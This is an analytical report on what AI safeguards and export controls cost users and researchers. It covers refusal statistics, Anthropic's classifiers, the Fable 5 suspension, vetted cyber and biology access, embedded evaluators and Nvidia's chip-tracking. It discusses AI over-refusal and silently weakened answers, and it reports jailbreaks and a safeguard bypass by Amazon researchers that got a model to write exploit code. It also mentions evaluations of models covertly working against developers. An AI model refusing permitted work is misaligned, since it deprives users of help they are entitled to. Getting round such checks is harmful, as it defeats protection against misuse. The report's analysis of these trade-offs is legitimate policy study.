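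Nurses, chemistry students and network administrators probably suffer most of the errors. Suppose 10 million users send 100 requests each, and a provider wrongly blocks a million of those billion requests. If the errors fell at random, about one user in ten would have a request wrongly blocked. If they all fell on 100,000 people in these groups, each would lose ten of their 100 requests. The average error rate would be 0.1 per cent in both cases.

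### The error rates Anthropic has published

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trains what it calls constitutional classifiers on examples generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. The list would permit a recipe for mustard but not one for mustard gas. An early prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of attempts to break it, but refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

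Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports tests of an improved version on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. The classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The classifiers also added 23.7 per cent to computing costs, so users may face higher prices or tighter usage limits even if the classifiers never block them.

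A later version runs a check that uses very little computation on all traffic and sends only the suspicious part, about 5.5 per cent, to a classifier that uses more. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says this adds about 1 per cent to computation and refuses 0.05 per cent of harmless queries, a rate 87 per cent lower than the original version's. The technical paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), instead gives 0.05 per cent as the share of all queries refused in a month-long trial on live traffic, though the difference matters little if dangerous requests are rare.

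The 87 per cent improvement is harder to accept, because it compares two different measurements. In Cunningham and colleagues' side-by-side comparison, the old system refuses 0.073 per cent of live traffic, so the drop to 0.05 per cent is a reduction of about a third. The reduction in computing overhead is better supported. They put the new system's overhead at 3.5 per cent of the old one's, which was 23.7 per cent. That gives about 0.8 per cent, close to the published figure.

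At a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent, a service would still block 500,000 of every billion requests. These classifiers covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier that also covers computer security will encounter many more harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones.

### Independent tests

Independent researchers usually test models on prompts chosen to be difficult, such as harmless questions that look dangerous. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six models on prompts from ten public test sets and found that the older sets of this kind had become too easy, because the models now answer nearly all of their harmless prompts. Models can still refuse many harder prompts even when the average refusal rate across all requests is very low. If one real request in 1,000 resembled the hard prompts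 and a classifier blocked 20 per cent of those, the overall refusal rate would rise by only 0.02 percentage points, but the people who send such requests would find the service unreliable.

Refusal rates also differ greatly between models. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 prompts about designing proteins. A third of the prompts involved ordinary human proteins, a third proteins from dangerous germs, and a third toxins or the most tightly regulated organisms. The task was worded in much the same way across the three groups. The models' overall refusal rates ranged from under 1 per cent to about 95 per cent.

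Those rates include refusals that may be justified, because a developer might reasonably want its model to refuse some of the riskier prompts. A better measure is the gap between a model's refusal rates on the riskiest and the safest prompts. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the largest gap, at 78.7 percentage points, so even if it refused all of the riskiest prompts, it refused at most 21.3 per cent of the safest. Six models refused more prompts overall but distinguished less well between safe and risky work.

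Low refusal rates can be a bad sign too, because a model that refuses almost nothing causes honest users no trouble but doesn't protect anyone else from misuse. Weidener and colleagues also tried 15 explicitly harmful prompts, five times each, and three of the models refused only one of the 75 attempts.

Counting refusals also misses partial answers. In the same study, about 16 per cent of responses addressed the task but left out substantial parts and added warnings. A student may be less likely than an expert to notice that something is missing. Refusals also depended on the general instructions given to the model. In a smaller test, changing these instructions altered the refusal rate by at least 27 percentage points for each of three non-Anthropic models, but by no more than 7 points for the two Anthropic models. A user who gets an unexplained refusal from one app may therefore get an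 answer from another app built on the same model.

### Fable 5's deliberately broad blocks

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with much broader classifiers than before. Fable shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and is available only to partners Anthropic has vetted. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable, an older and weaker model, initially Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, so the user still gets an answer but loses some quality. Fortune (2026) quoted early company data showing that at least 95 per cent of Fable sessions never switched models.

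The remaining sessions, up to 5 per cent, can't be compared directly with the earlier 0.05 per cent of requests, because a session can contain many requests. If a typical session had 20 requests and an affected session had one switch, 5 per cent of sessions would be 0.25 per cent of requests. That would still be five times the earlier rate, though some of those switches would have been correct.

Many of the wrong blocks were intentional. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless, so that someone who narrowly evades a classifier reaches only low-risk material. Anthropic made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable than for any earlier model, and accepted that it would block many more legitimate requests.

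Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. This affected people asking about their symptoms, students learning biology and patients trying to understand laboratory results. In August Anthropic retrained the classifier with more detailed exceptions, and its own tests showed about 85 per cent fewer biology questions being switched to a weaker model. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, and Anthropic promised professionals a separate route through trusted access.

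Programmers, by contrast, at first had more harmless requests flagged during routine coding and debugging, because of a classifier that Anthropic added at the end of June. The safeguards in the next version of the model, Fable 5.1, wrongly block 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity requests, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Part of this improvement came from a policy change that lets users ask the model to find software vulnerabilities, which removes false positives for those requests without making the classifier more accurate.

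Published figures on other languages are harder to find. Anthropic translated some of its training examples into other languages, but its headline refusal rates are overall figures, which could hide a much higher error rate for a language with few speakers.

One of Fable's safeguards limited help with developing advanced AI models and, at first, did so without notifying users. Anthropic estimated that it would affect 0.03 per cent of traffic, according to Fortune (2026). The company later apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and made the restriction visible. Users who can see that they have been blocked can try another model or complain, but those who unknowingly receive a deliberately weakened answer may rely on it, and the developer won't hear about the mistake.

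### The suspension of Fable 5

Three days after Fable's launch, nobody outside the American government could be sure of keeping access to it. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control order that barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

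Anthropic chose how to comply with the government's order. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed a German student in Boston, whom the order covered, and cut off an American travelling in Berlin, whom it did not.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who found a way to bypass some of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026), their technique got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says every model it tested, including several older and weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration, and that the bypass exposed only routine defensive work. If so, cutting off Fable prevented very little misuse, because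 an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere.

That account comes from a company with a strong interest in defending its product, and the government may have had information it didn't share. Officials who learn of a flaw in a powerful new model's safeguards can't tell immediately how serious it is, and a short suspension can be reversed, unlike a successful attack on a hospital or power grid. The argument for suspending access is strongest in the first few days and weakens as testing continues. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

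When Fable was suspended, most people lost only the difference between it and the next best model, since Anthropic's other models kept working. Fable had been available for only three days, so few businesses could have come to depend on it. The total loss could still be large. If a million people would each have saved five minutes a day by using Fable, they lost 1.5 million hours over the 18 days without it, 45 times the loss from the million wrong blocks in the earlier example. A suspension a year after launch would probably have done more damage, since companies would have built products on the model and hospitals might have relied on it.

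Security teams may have lost more, because Mythos 5 was helping vetted organisations find weaknesses in software before attackers did. The government approved its return to a group of American organisations on 26 June, but at the end of the month Anthropic was still negotiating access for other partners in the US and abroad. Any delay in repairing software leaves its users exposed to attack, even if they have never used an AI model.

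The settlement also left programmers with less freedom to use Fable than they had at launch. The classifier that Anthropic trained to satisfy the government blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic has since proposed that the industry score jailbreaks by how much new capability they provide, how many tasks they work on, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easily others could find them. Under such a system, a bypass that works on one task and provides no capability that weaker models lack would rarely justify a global suspension.

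### Identity and age checks

Identity checks can make a restriction more precise, but they also reduce the privacy of everyone they cover. If Anthropic had already checked its users' nationality, it could have kept Fable running for Americans. Foreign users would still have lost access, and the company would have held passport details for many people who only wanted help with homework or email.

Some developers already check identity for particular services. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking certain organisations for a government identity document before they could use its most advanced models in their own software. That September it announced that ChatGPT would estimate whether a user was under 18 and apply the teenage version when unsure, and that adults could prove their age to use the adult version.

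Age estimates produce errors, as safeguard classifiers do. A hypothetical service that has 100 million adult users and mistakes 5 per cent of them for teenagers would ask 5 million adults for proof of age. If 4 per cent of those had no document the service accepts, 200,000 adults would be left with a version meant for children. Many others may stop using the service because they don't want to send a stranger their passport. The World Bank estimates that about 800 million people worldwide have no official proof of identity. A service can also reject valid documents because it doesn't recognise the country's format or because the holder's name has changed.

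Identity documents are valuable to thieves. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that attackers had broken into a contractor's system and might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which had been collected to settle disputes about age. An AI provider could reduce this risk by having a separate company check the document, report only that the person is over 18, and delete the image. But a nationality check under an export order might require keeping records that the government can inspect, which would make it difficult to delete the image early.

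Safeguards can also lead a provider to keep more of what people type. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread across many requests. Under that rule, a law firm or clinic could not use those models and also promise clients that nobody else would keep their information. Anthropic has since let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 without retention, and has announced a system that would store the data in infrastructure controlled by its business customers.

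### Regional blocks

OpenAI and Anthropic offer their services only in listed countries, and neither list includes China or Russia. Services usually enforce such limits by checking internet addresses, telephone numbers and payment details. A determined attacker can get round these checks with a borrowed account and a virtual private network, which makes traffic appear to come from another country. A pensioner in Novosibirsk is less likely to know how to do this, and a French tourist in Shanghai may lose access to a service that works at home.

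Rules based on ownership also affect people outside unsupported regions. Since September 2025 Anthropic has refused to serve companies that are more than half owned by firms from those regions, wherever the companies operate. An accountant in Singapore who isn't Chinese can therefore lose access at work because their employer has a Chinese parent company.

A country's own government may be responsible for part of the loss. China also blocks ChatGPT, so most people there would still have trouble reaching it if OpenAI lifted its restrictions. In 2023 OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks after the national data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. People in blocked countries may switch to downloadable models. This restores some of the lost benefit, but it also means that a regional block prevents less misuse than the number of people it excludes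 would suggest.

### What users gain in return

Users disadvantaged by these limits also benefit from safer models. A patient benefits if a classifier stops an attack on a hospital's computers, even if the same classifier once blocked an explanation of the patient's blood test. The fall in the jailbreak success rate from 86 to 4.4 per cent suggests that the classifiers make misuse harder, though it doesn't measure how many attacks they prevent.

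The benefit against scams is less certain. A request to write a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice looks the same whether or not the invoice exists, so a classifier that reads only that request has little evidence of fraud. Monitoring accounts for thousands of similar requests could work better, but it would also mean more surveillance of ordinary customers. Requests about weapons and advanced computer attacks are easier for a classifier to recognise, and Anthropic's published systems mainly address those dangers.

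Anthropic also defends its safeguards by saying that it could not release stronger models without them. It says that perfecting the biology classifier first would have delayed Fable by weeks or months. The average user is much better off with eight weeks of Fable, in which 5 per cent of sessions sometimes fall back to Opus, than with an eight-week delay. Even someone who asks only about biology is no worse off, because they would have used Opus during the delay.

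This defence depends on what the company would otherwise have done. A developer under pressure from competitors might have released Fable on the same day with narrower safeguards. In that case, the patient who got a weaker answer about a blood test lost something, and that loss has to be weighed against any misuse the broader safeguards prevented.

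## What do the controls cost researchers?

Some researchers run into a model's restrictions because of what they study, whereas most people do so by accident. Safety evaluators try to make models misbehave, security engineers attack software to repair it, and virologists ask about viruses. Academic machine-learning groups have a different problem, usually a shortage of chips. When any of these researchers has to stop or settle for less, people who would have used the results also lose out.

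### Outside evaluators and the safe harbour

A researcher who tries many ways round a safeguard looks like an attacker to the provider, which may close the account. The researcher may also fear a lawsuit for breaking the terms of use. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes two voluntary commitments for AI companies. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith research in the public interest from legal action if it followed established practice for disclosing security flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect the same research from account closure. The most important condition is that a company should not be the sole judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic then were under their own policies.

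Much of the idea reappeared in the code of practice for general-purpose AI that the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies can voluntarily sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. In return, evaluators must meet conditions such as leaving users' confidential data alone. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

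In the United States, by contrast, six technology companies signed a White House document in September 2026 pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The pledge is voluntary. It helps evaluators a company chooses to work with, but does little for a graduate student who finds a flaw without being invited to look.

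Safeguards can also distort a researcher's results without stopping the research. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent and Fable 5.1, the same model with stricter safeguards, scored 55.8 per cent. Anthropic says the safeguards probably lowered Fable's results. Because blocked requests usually go to an Opus model, an outsider who tests Fable may be measuring a mixture of two models. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) advises scientists to record the exact model, the time and every switch between models, because others may otherwise be unable to reproduce their work. To measure what the model could do if someone broke its safeguards, an evaluator needs the version without them, which only the company can provide.

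### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised a few evaluators much deeper access. These "embedded" evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly an employee's access, so they could watch training and question staff as well as test the finished model. Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic pays for this work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

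The next arrangement was more independent. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given desks, company equipment and internal tools to six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* says the six can't see customer data or exchanges with lawyers, and that Anthropic normally withholds the models' architecture. METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can demand redactions within narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can tell the public if it thinks the redactions go too far.

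Evaluators had to negotiate for this freedom. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that, as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, but said it reserved the right to approve reports by firms it hadn't worked with before. The companies fear that evaluators could carry trade secrets to a rival. One safeguard under discussion would stop people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets but leave fewer evaluators available in a small profession.

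OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of groups but judged that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Apollo's team of six has four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

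Employees may also be reluctant to talk to outside evaluators. While OpenAI was still finalising these contracts, it dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to engage with third parties. That fear could deprive evaluators of information even if OpenAI's account is right.

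Embedding researchers in an AI company gives a few people a detailed view, but it doesn't replace testing by many. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a leading AI company, because they will spend most of their time keeping up with its internal documents. Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research told NPR that test results often reveal little beyond the specific settings tested. If so, outsiders who each try something different can add a lot, and a safe harbour would protect them.

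### Defenders in computer security

Cyber defenders often need the same help from a model that an attacker would ask for. Many have met high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI has measured how much its vetted-access programme, Daybreak, changes those rates. The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, removes the external safeguards from general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. The higher tier, Daybreak Red, offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less.

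OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often two models completed a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or linking several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent for the public and 2.0 per cent for Blue users, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 per cent. Blue users gained little because GPT-5.6 Sol itself refuses such requests even when no external classifier blocks them.

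These figures overstate the problem for most defenders, who mainly review code, analyse malware and respond to incidents. OpenAI recommends Blue for that work. But an engineer whose job is to attack their employer's systems gains almost nothing from Blue. The figures also predate GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September flagship, so they may not apply to its refusals, though OpenAI again offers less restricted cyber abilities through Daybreak.

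The controls can also harm people who use the software. OpenAI says it used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 flaws in a popular operating system's core that could give an attacker extra privileges. If a model refuses to help a defender search for such flaws, those flaws may go unfixed for longer, and the people whose computers are at risk won't know about the refusal.

Daybreak accepts individuals as well as organisations. Applicants must verify their identity, make legal declarations about their work and accept monitoring. Individuals must also log in with a hardware security key. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers with different conditions, listed below as of the start of December.

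| Tier | Work allowed | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals on paid plans | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attack tests and writing exploits | Organisations | Two weeks, but currently longer because of high demand |
| Specialized Access | Attack tests on critical infrastructure and research into the most severe techniques | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | None |

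The wait for offensive work has grown. In July, when there was only one level of access, Anthropic aimed to decide within two business days, according to its *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*. A two-week wait can be longer than the job if a client has hired a testing firm for a single week. Applicants for the lower tiers lose less, and those who qualify for Defense Access can use it while Anthropic considers them for a higher tier.

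The conditions favour established organisations. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. Independent bug hunters can confirm vulnerabilities under Defense Access, but they can't get the tier for writing exploits, even with an excellent record. Firms need separate approval to use the model for clients, and Anthropic doesn't yet approve products that let customers prompt the model.

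An organisation's location and clients can also affect its access. Anthropic said in October that it considers whether a government could compel an organisation to hand over its access, and that it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It could therefore refuse an honest defender because of the country they work in. An earlier Anthropic programme, Project Glasswing, grew from about 50 organisations to about 200 in more than 15 countries. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* names no countries in Africa, Latin America or South-East Asia, although its list may be incomplete.

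Neither company appears to have published how many people apply to these schemes, how many it refuses, or how refusals differ by country and size of organisation. Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell whether vetting turns away a few doubtful applicants or a large share of honest ones. Defenders who are left out get some of the benefit indirectly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that the model now powers the company's code-scanning product, and also announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software.

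### Life scientists

Fable still blocks biology research questions and sends them to an Opus model instead, which is often a bigger obstacle for life scientists than money. Anthropic's *Team plan for scientists terms* sets the price of a premium seat at $15 a month for laboratories in universities and non-profit institutes, so ten seats cost $1,800 a year, but these laboratories face the same block as everyone else. Companies, including biotechnology start-ups, don't qualify for the discount and pay the normal price.

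How much researchers lose when they are blocked from Mythos depends on which model they can use instead. In Anthropic's laboratory tests, nearly half of the proteins that Mythos 5.1 designed to attach to chosen targets did so, compared with a typical 10 to 15 per cent in the field. A team with the budget to test 100 designs could get about 50 working candidates instead of 10 to 15. Scientists without access to Mythos can still use Opus, however. In a later protein-design test, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1 per cent and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6 per cent without safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The loss is therefore small unless Opus's own safeguards restrict its answers.

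On a broader set of scientific tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent and the same model with Mythos safeguards scored 75.3 per cent. That small gap is an average, and a virologist could lose far more than an astronomer. All these scores come from the company that sells the models. Scientists' complaints are more vivid but no easier to generalise from. In June, an anonymous biologist warned in *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, written for Cremieux, that merely having a history of interest in biology could lead a model to refuse every query. Anthropic has since narrowed the block on basic questions.

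Biologists got vetted access later than defenders did. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, it had enrolled only the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program, which it runs with the US government. Mythos 5.1 was also available only to American organisations. By late November, researchers could apply to use Mythos 5.2.

OpenAI concedes in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers. The access programmes it offers as a remedy are for organisations, not individuals. Under the terms in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, an organisation must name a person responsible for insider threats and report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. It must also cover OpenAI's costs if someone uses its access in breach of the terms and a third party makes a claim, unless it is a government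 body legally barred from agreeing to this. A drug company has lawyers and security staff for such duties, but a five-person laboratory may decide that a weaker model is less trouble. OpenAI restricts its most capable biology model, GPT-Rosalind, still further, to institutions it considers eligible, and describes it in *Request access* as a research preview.

### University computing: controls or money?

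Academic machine-learning groups complain about access to computing more than about refusals. Asking what a group could get without the controls helps separate their effect from that of a lack of money. In 2024 Princeton University bought 300 H100s for research on large models. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost $9 million. Princeton needs no export licence, so abolishing the chip controls would not get it any more chips.

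The answer is much the same for a university in an allied country. At the upper estimate of $125 a chip per year, landmark servers for a cluster of that size would cost

300 × $125 = $37,500 a year,

or about 0.4 per cent of the price of the chips. Delays and rising prices could add more, but the main obstacle is still the $9 million. Even with that money, the university would be far from the frontier. DePue's group estimated that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on 4,500 Blackwell chips, fifteen times as many as Princeton bought and of a faster generation.

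Public machines come closer to that scale. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened in Bristol in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia superchips, and the University of Texas planned its Horizon system for 2026 with 4,000 Blackwell chips. But whole research communities share these machines. If 200 projects split Isambard-AI equally, each would have about 27 chips. Since 2024, the National AI Research Resource pilot in the United States has given researchers time on government computers and on services that companies donate.

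Researchers can still do useful work with a few chips. Khandelwal and colleagues showed in *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) that academics could reproduce Pythia-1B, a small language model, on 4 GPUs in 18 days. Its developers had used 64 GPUs for 3 days, so better settings cut the computing from 192 GPU-days to 72. Such methods help academics train small models, but researchers allocated 27 chips still can't do the work of a frontier laboratory.

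Chinese universities can't legally buy the leading American chips without a licence, however much they can spend. Reuters reported in January 2024, based on public tender documents, that Tsinghua University had bought about 80 A100s after the 2022 ban. A university that needed 80 chips could probably rent them abroad without reaching the November rule's threshold of about 760 H100s, unless the data centre's other Chinese customers pushed the total over it. The rules therefore make modest experiments more awkward for Chinese academics and very large ones much harder.

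Controls can also affect foreign researchers who work in the United States. More than half of new American doctorates in computer science go to people on temporary visas. A nationality check during June's suspension of Fable 5 would have denied doctoral students in many laboratories the access their professors had.

Restrictions meant to stop rivals from copying a model can also limit academic research. Anthropic, for example, no longer lets new developer accounts edit Claude's earlier messages while keeping the record of its reasoning. This blocks a known method of extracting that reasoning, but it may also prevent an experiment on how a model reacts when someone changes its past statements.

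### Open-weight models

Researchers can avoid many of these limits with open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights. No provider can close their account or change the model halfway through an experiment. Researchers can inspect the model's internal calculations, retrain it, and remove its safeguards to measure how it behaves without them. A scientist in a country that Anthropic or OpenAI doesn't serve can do the same work as one in California if they have the hardware.

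The hardware is a serious condition. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, which take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone need nine chips, and in practice a laboratory would use two servers of eight. At $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to

16 × $2 × 24 = $768 a day.

Many universities can afford this for a week but not for a year. Smaller models are far cheaper, but results from them may not hold for larger ones. Testing an open model also doesn't show whether the safeguards on Fable or Astra work.

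Restricting open weights would prevent some research that no access scheme can fully replace. DePue's analysis of Blackwell fingerprints, for example, depended on published weights, and the Chinese companies would have had little reason to grant him vetted access for it. A restriction on new releases would leave existing copies in circulation, so the damage to research would be small at first and grow as those models became outdated.

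The same openness is also dangerous, because a developer can't recall a downloaded model and a malicious user can remove its safeguards as easily as an evaluator can. But as with safeguards on commercial services, restricting access to a model prevents little misuse unless the model has a serious capability that downloadable models lack. The restriction hinders researchers whether or not it prevents misuse.

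### Research status as a route for misuse

Some people who ask for dangerous help are real scientists, which is the strongest reason to be wary of research exemptions. In September Anthropic described five cases from late 2025 to mid-2026. In one, a user with ties to a military research institute wanted help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. After Claude refused, the user turned to virtual private networks to reach less restricted models (Leong, 2026, *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*). Anthropic blocked the researchers but couldn't determine whether they meant harm (Tom's Guide, *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*).

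These cases are good evidence against exempting everyone with a university address. They are weaker evidence against vetted access, because the reported users got round the controls instead of passing a check. Their concealment is also hard to interpret. Someone planning a weapon would hide their location, but so would a harmless scientist in an unsupported country, who otherwise couldn't use Claude.

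### Which remedy helps whom

A safe harbour suits evaluators because it grants no new capability and only stops a company from suing or banning them for testing what they can already access. Attackers may claim to be researchers, so the protection needs conditions, such as reporting flaws privately first and not passing on dangerous output. An independent body could decide disputed cases.

Defenders and life scientists need some form of vetting to get capabilities that remain blocked. Under the present schemes, Anthropic can withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees a breach of its policies, and OpenAI reserves a similar right for its biology programme. A researcher who depends on that access may still hesitate to publish something embarrassing about the company, a problem that Longpre and colleagues identified in 2024. An outside appeal and published figures on refusals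 would both reduce the problem.

For the riskiest work, a secure research facility could let researchers use an unrestricted model without letting them take it away. Statistical agencies already do this with confidential census records. Approved researchers work on the agency's systems, and staff check the results before releasing them. Embedded evaluation is similar, except that the company under examination runs the facility. A public facility would be more independent, but it would have room for few researchers and would exclude people who can't travel or pass a background check.

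Public computing helps researchers who are short of money, but it does not help when their questions are blocked. It is most useful with open-weight models, because a group without its own chips or vetted status can then study a model that does not change between experiments. If the operator admits only citizens or residents, however, researchers in restricted countries will be no better off.

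## Who operates the controls, and to whom do they answer?

Someone has to read the location reports, vet the customers, set the classifier's threshold and decide what happens after an alarm. A careless or biased operator can cut off lawful users or let smugglers through. The table compares six possible operators.

| Operator | What it can see | What might tempt it | Staff | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
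| Chip maker | Its own sales, and the chips that report to it | Keeping a large customer, or dropping doubtful ones too readily | Many engineers, a new compliance team | Its board and the export regulator |
| Cloud provider | Tenants, chip-hours and power use in its own data centres | Keeping the rent, or refusing whole nationalities to be safe | Enough at large firms, few at small ones | The regulator and its chip supplier |
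| AI developer | Requests and accounts on its own service | Keeping paying users, or blocking too much to avoid blame | Large teams at the leading firms | Regulators and courts |
| National regulator | Whatever companies must report or hand over | Protecting exports, or using the controls as leverage abroad | A small agency for a worldwide trade | Ministers, the legislature and, to a limited extent, courts |
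| Private auditor | What the client or the law lets it see | Keeping the client, or finding problems it can charge to fix | A young profession | Whoever hires or registers it |
| International body | What member states allow | Sparing powerful members, or widening its own mandate | None yet | Member states |

### Nvidia as seller and verifier

Nvidia can monitor its chips more closely than any outsider can. It knows its direct customers, can check the chips' signatures and, according to TecnoAndroid, receives the data from the Fleet Intelligence software. But the software can cryptographically verify the identity of only Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. For older Hopper chips, the reliability of a report depends on the server that sends it, which the customer controls.

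Nvidia also sells through companies that build its chips into servers, so it may not know the final buyer. Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, but one customer, Megaspeed, reportedly imported at least 136,000.

Nvidia earns as much from a diverted chip as from any other. If the company discovers the diversion, it may lose a customer and strengthen the argument for tighter rules. Authorities and journalists had found cases of diversion by October 2026, but Nvidia still described them as insignificant, according to Infobae. Huang made his admission to the Senate two months later.

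Fear of punishment can lead a seller to cut off lawful buyers. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Lowyat.NET's *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. While chips are scarce, the decision costs Nvidia little because it can sell the same servers elsewhere, but a lawful Malaysian buyer could lose a year's expansion.

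BIS can check some of Nvidia's work. American export rules require companies to keep export records for five years and produce them on request, and BIS agents can visit a foreign site if the host government agrees. TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia hasn't explained how these audits will verify locations with Fleet Intelligence. The location data would omit any chip whose owner never installed the software. To notice that those chips were missing, BIS would need a complete list of sales, including those by server makers.

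The countries that receive the chips can see even less. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has asked Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its GPUs so that Malaysia can help prevent illegal re-exports. Customers may have good commercial reasons to keep their orders private, but Nvidia could give the list to Malaysian customs without publishing it.

Nvidia has promised stronger internal checks. It is hiring a chief compliance officer who will report to both the chief executive and the board, and the board has formed a committee on national security and export controls, according to Business Standard. Direct access to the board makes the officer harder for a sales team to ignore, but the officer still works for the company that profits from chip sales. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, criticised the existing controls after Nvidia's general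 counsel, Tim Teter, testified. Mast said the company had probably had controls suited to a maker of video game chips, as KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports.

### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed bought Nvidia servers for data centres in South-East Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal at the time. American officials suspect that some of its chips also went to China. Megaspeed denies this, and the Commerce and Justice departments announced no charges against it in their joint statement of mid-November 2026, according to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026).

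Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, writes that Nvidia audited Megaspeed late in 2025 at the government's request and found about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips, leaving 50,000 (37 per cent) unaccounted for. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers.

According to Business Today's *Nvidia intervened in US’ probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling case*, Nvidia told the government that its inspections had found the hardware where it was supposed to be, but trade records indicated that its inventory left out 50,000 chips sold through hardware partners. If those records are right, Nvidia's inspectors could have found every chip on their list and still missed more than a third of the total.

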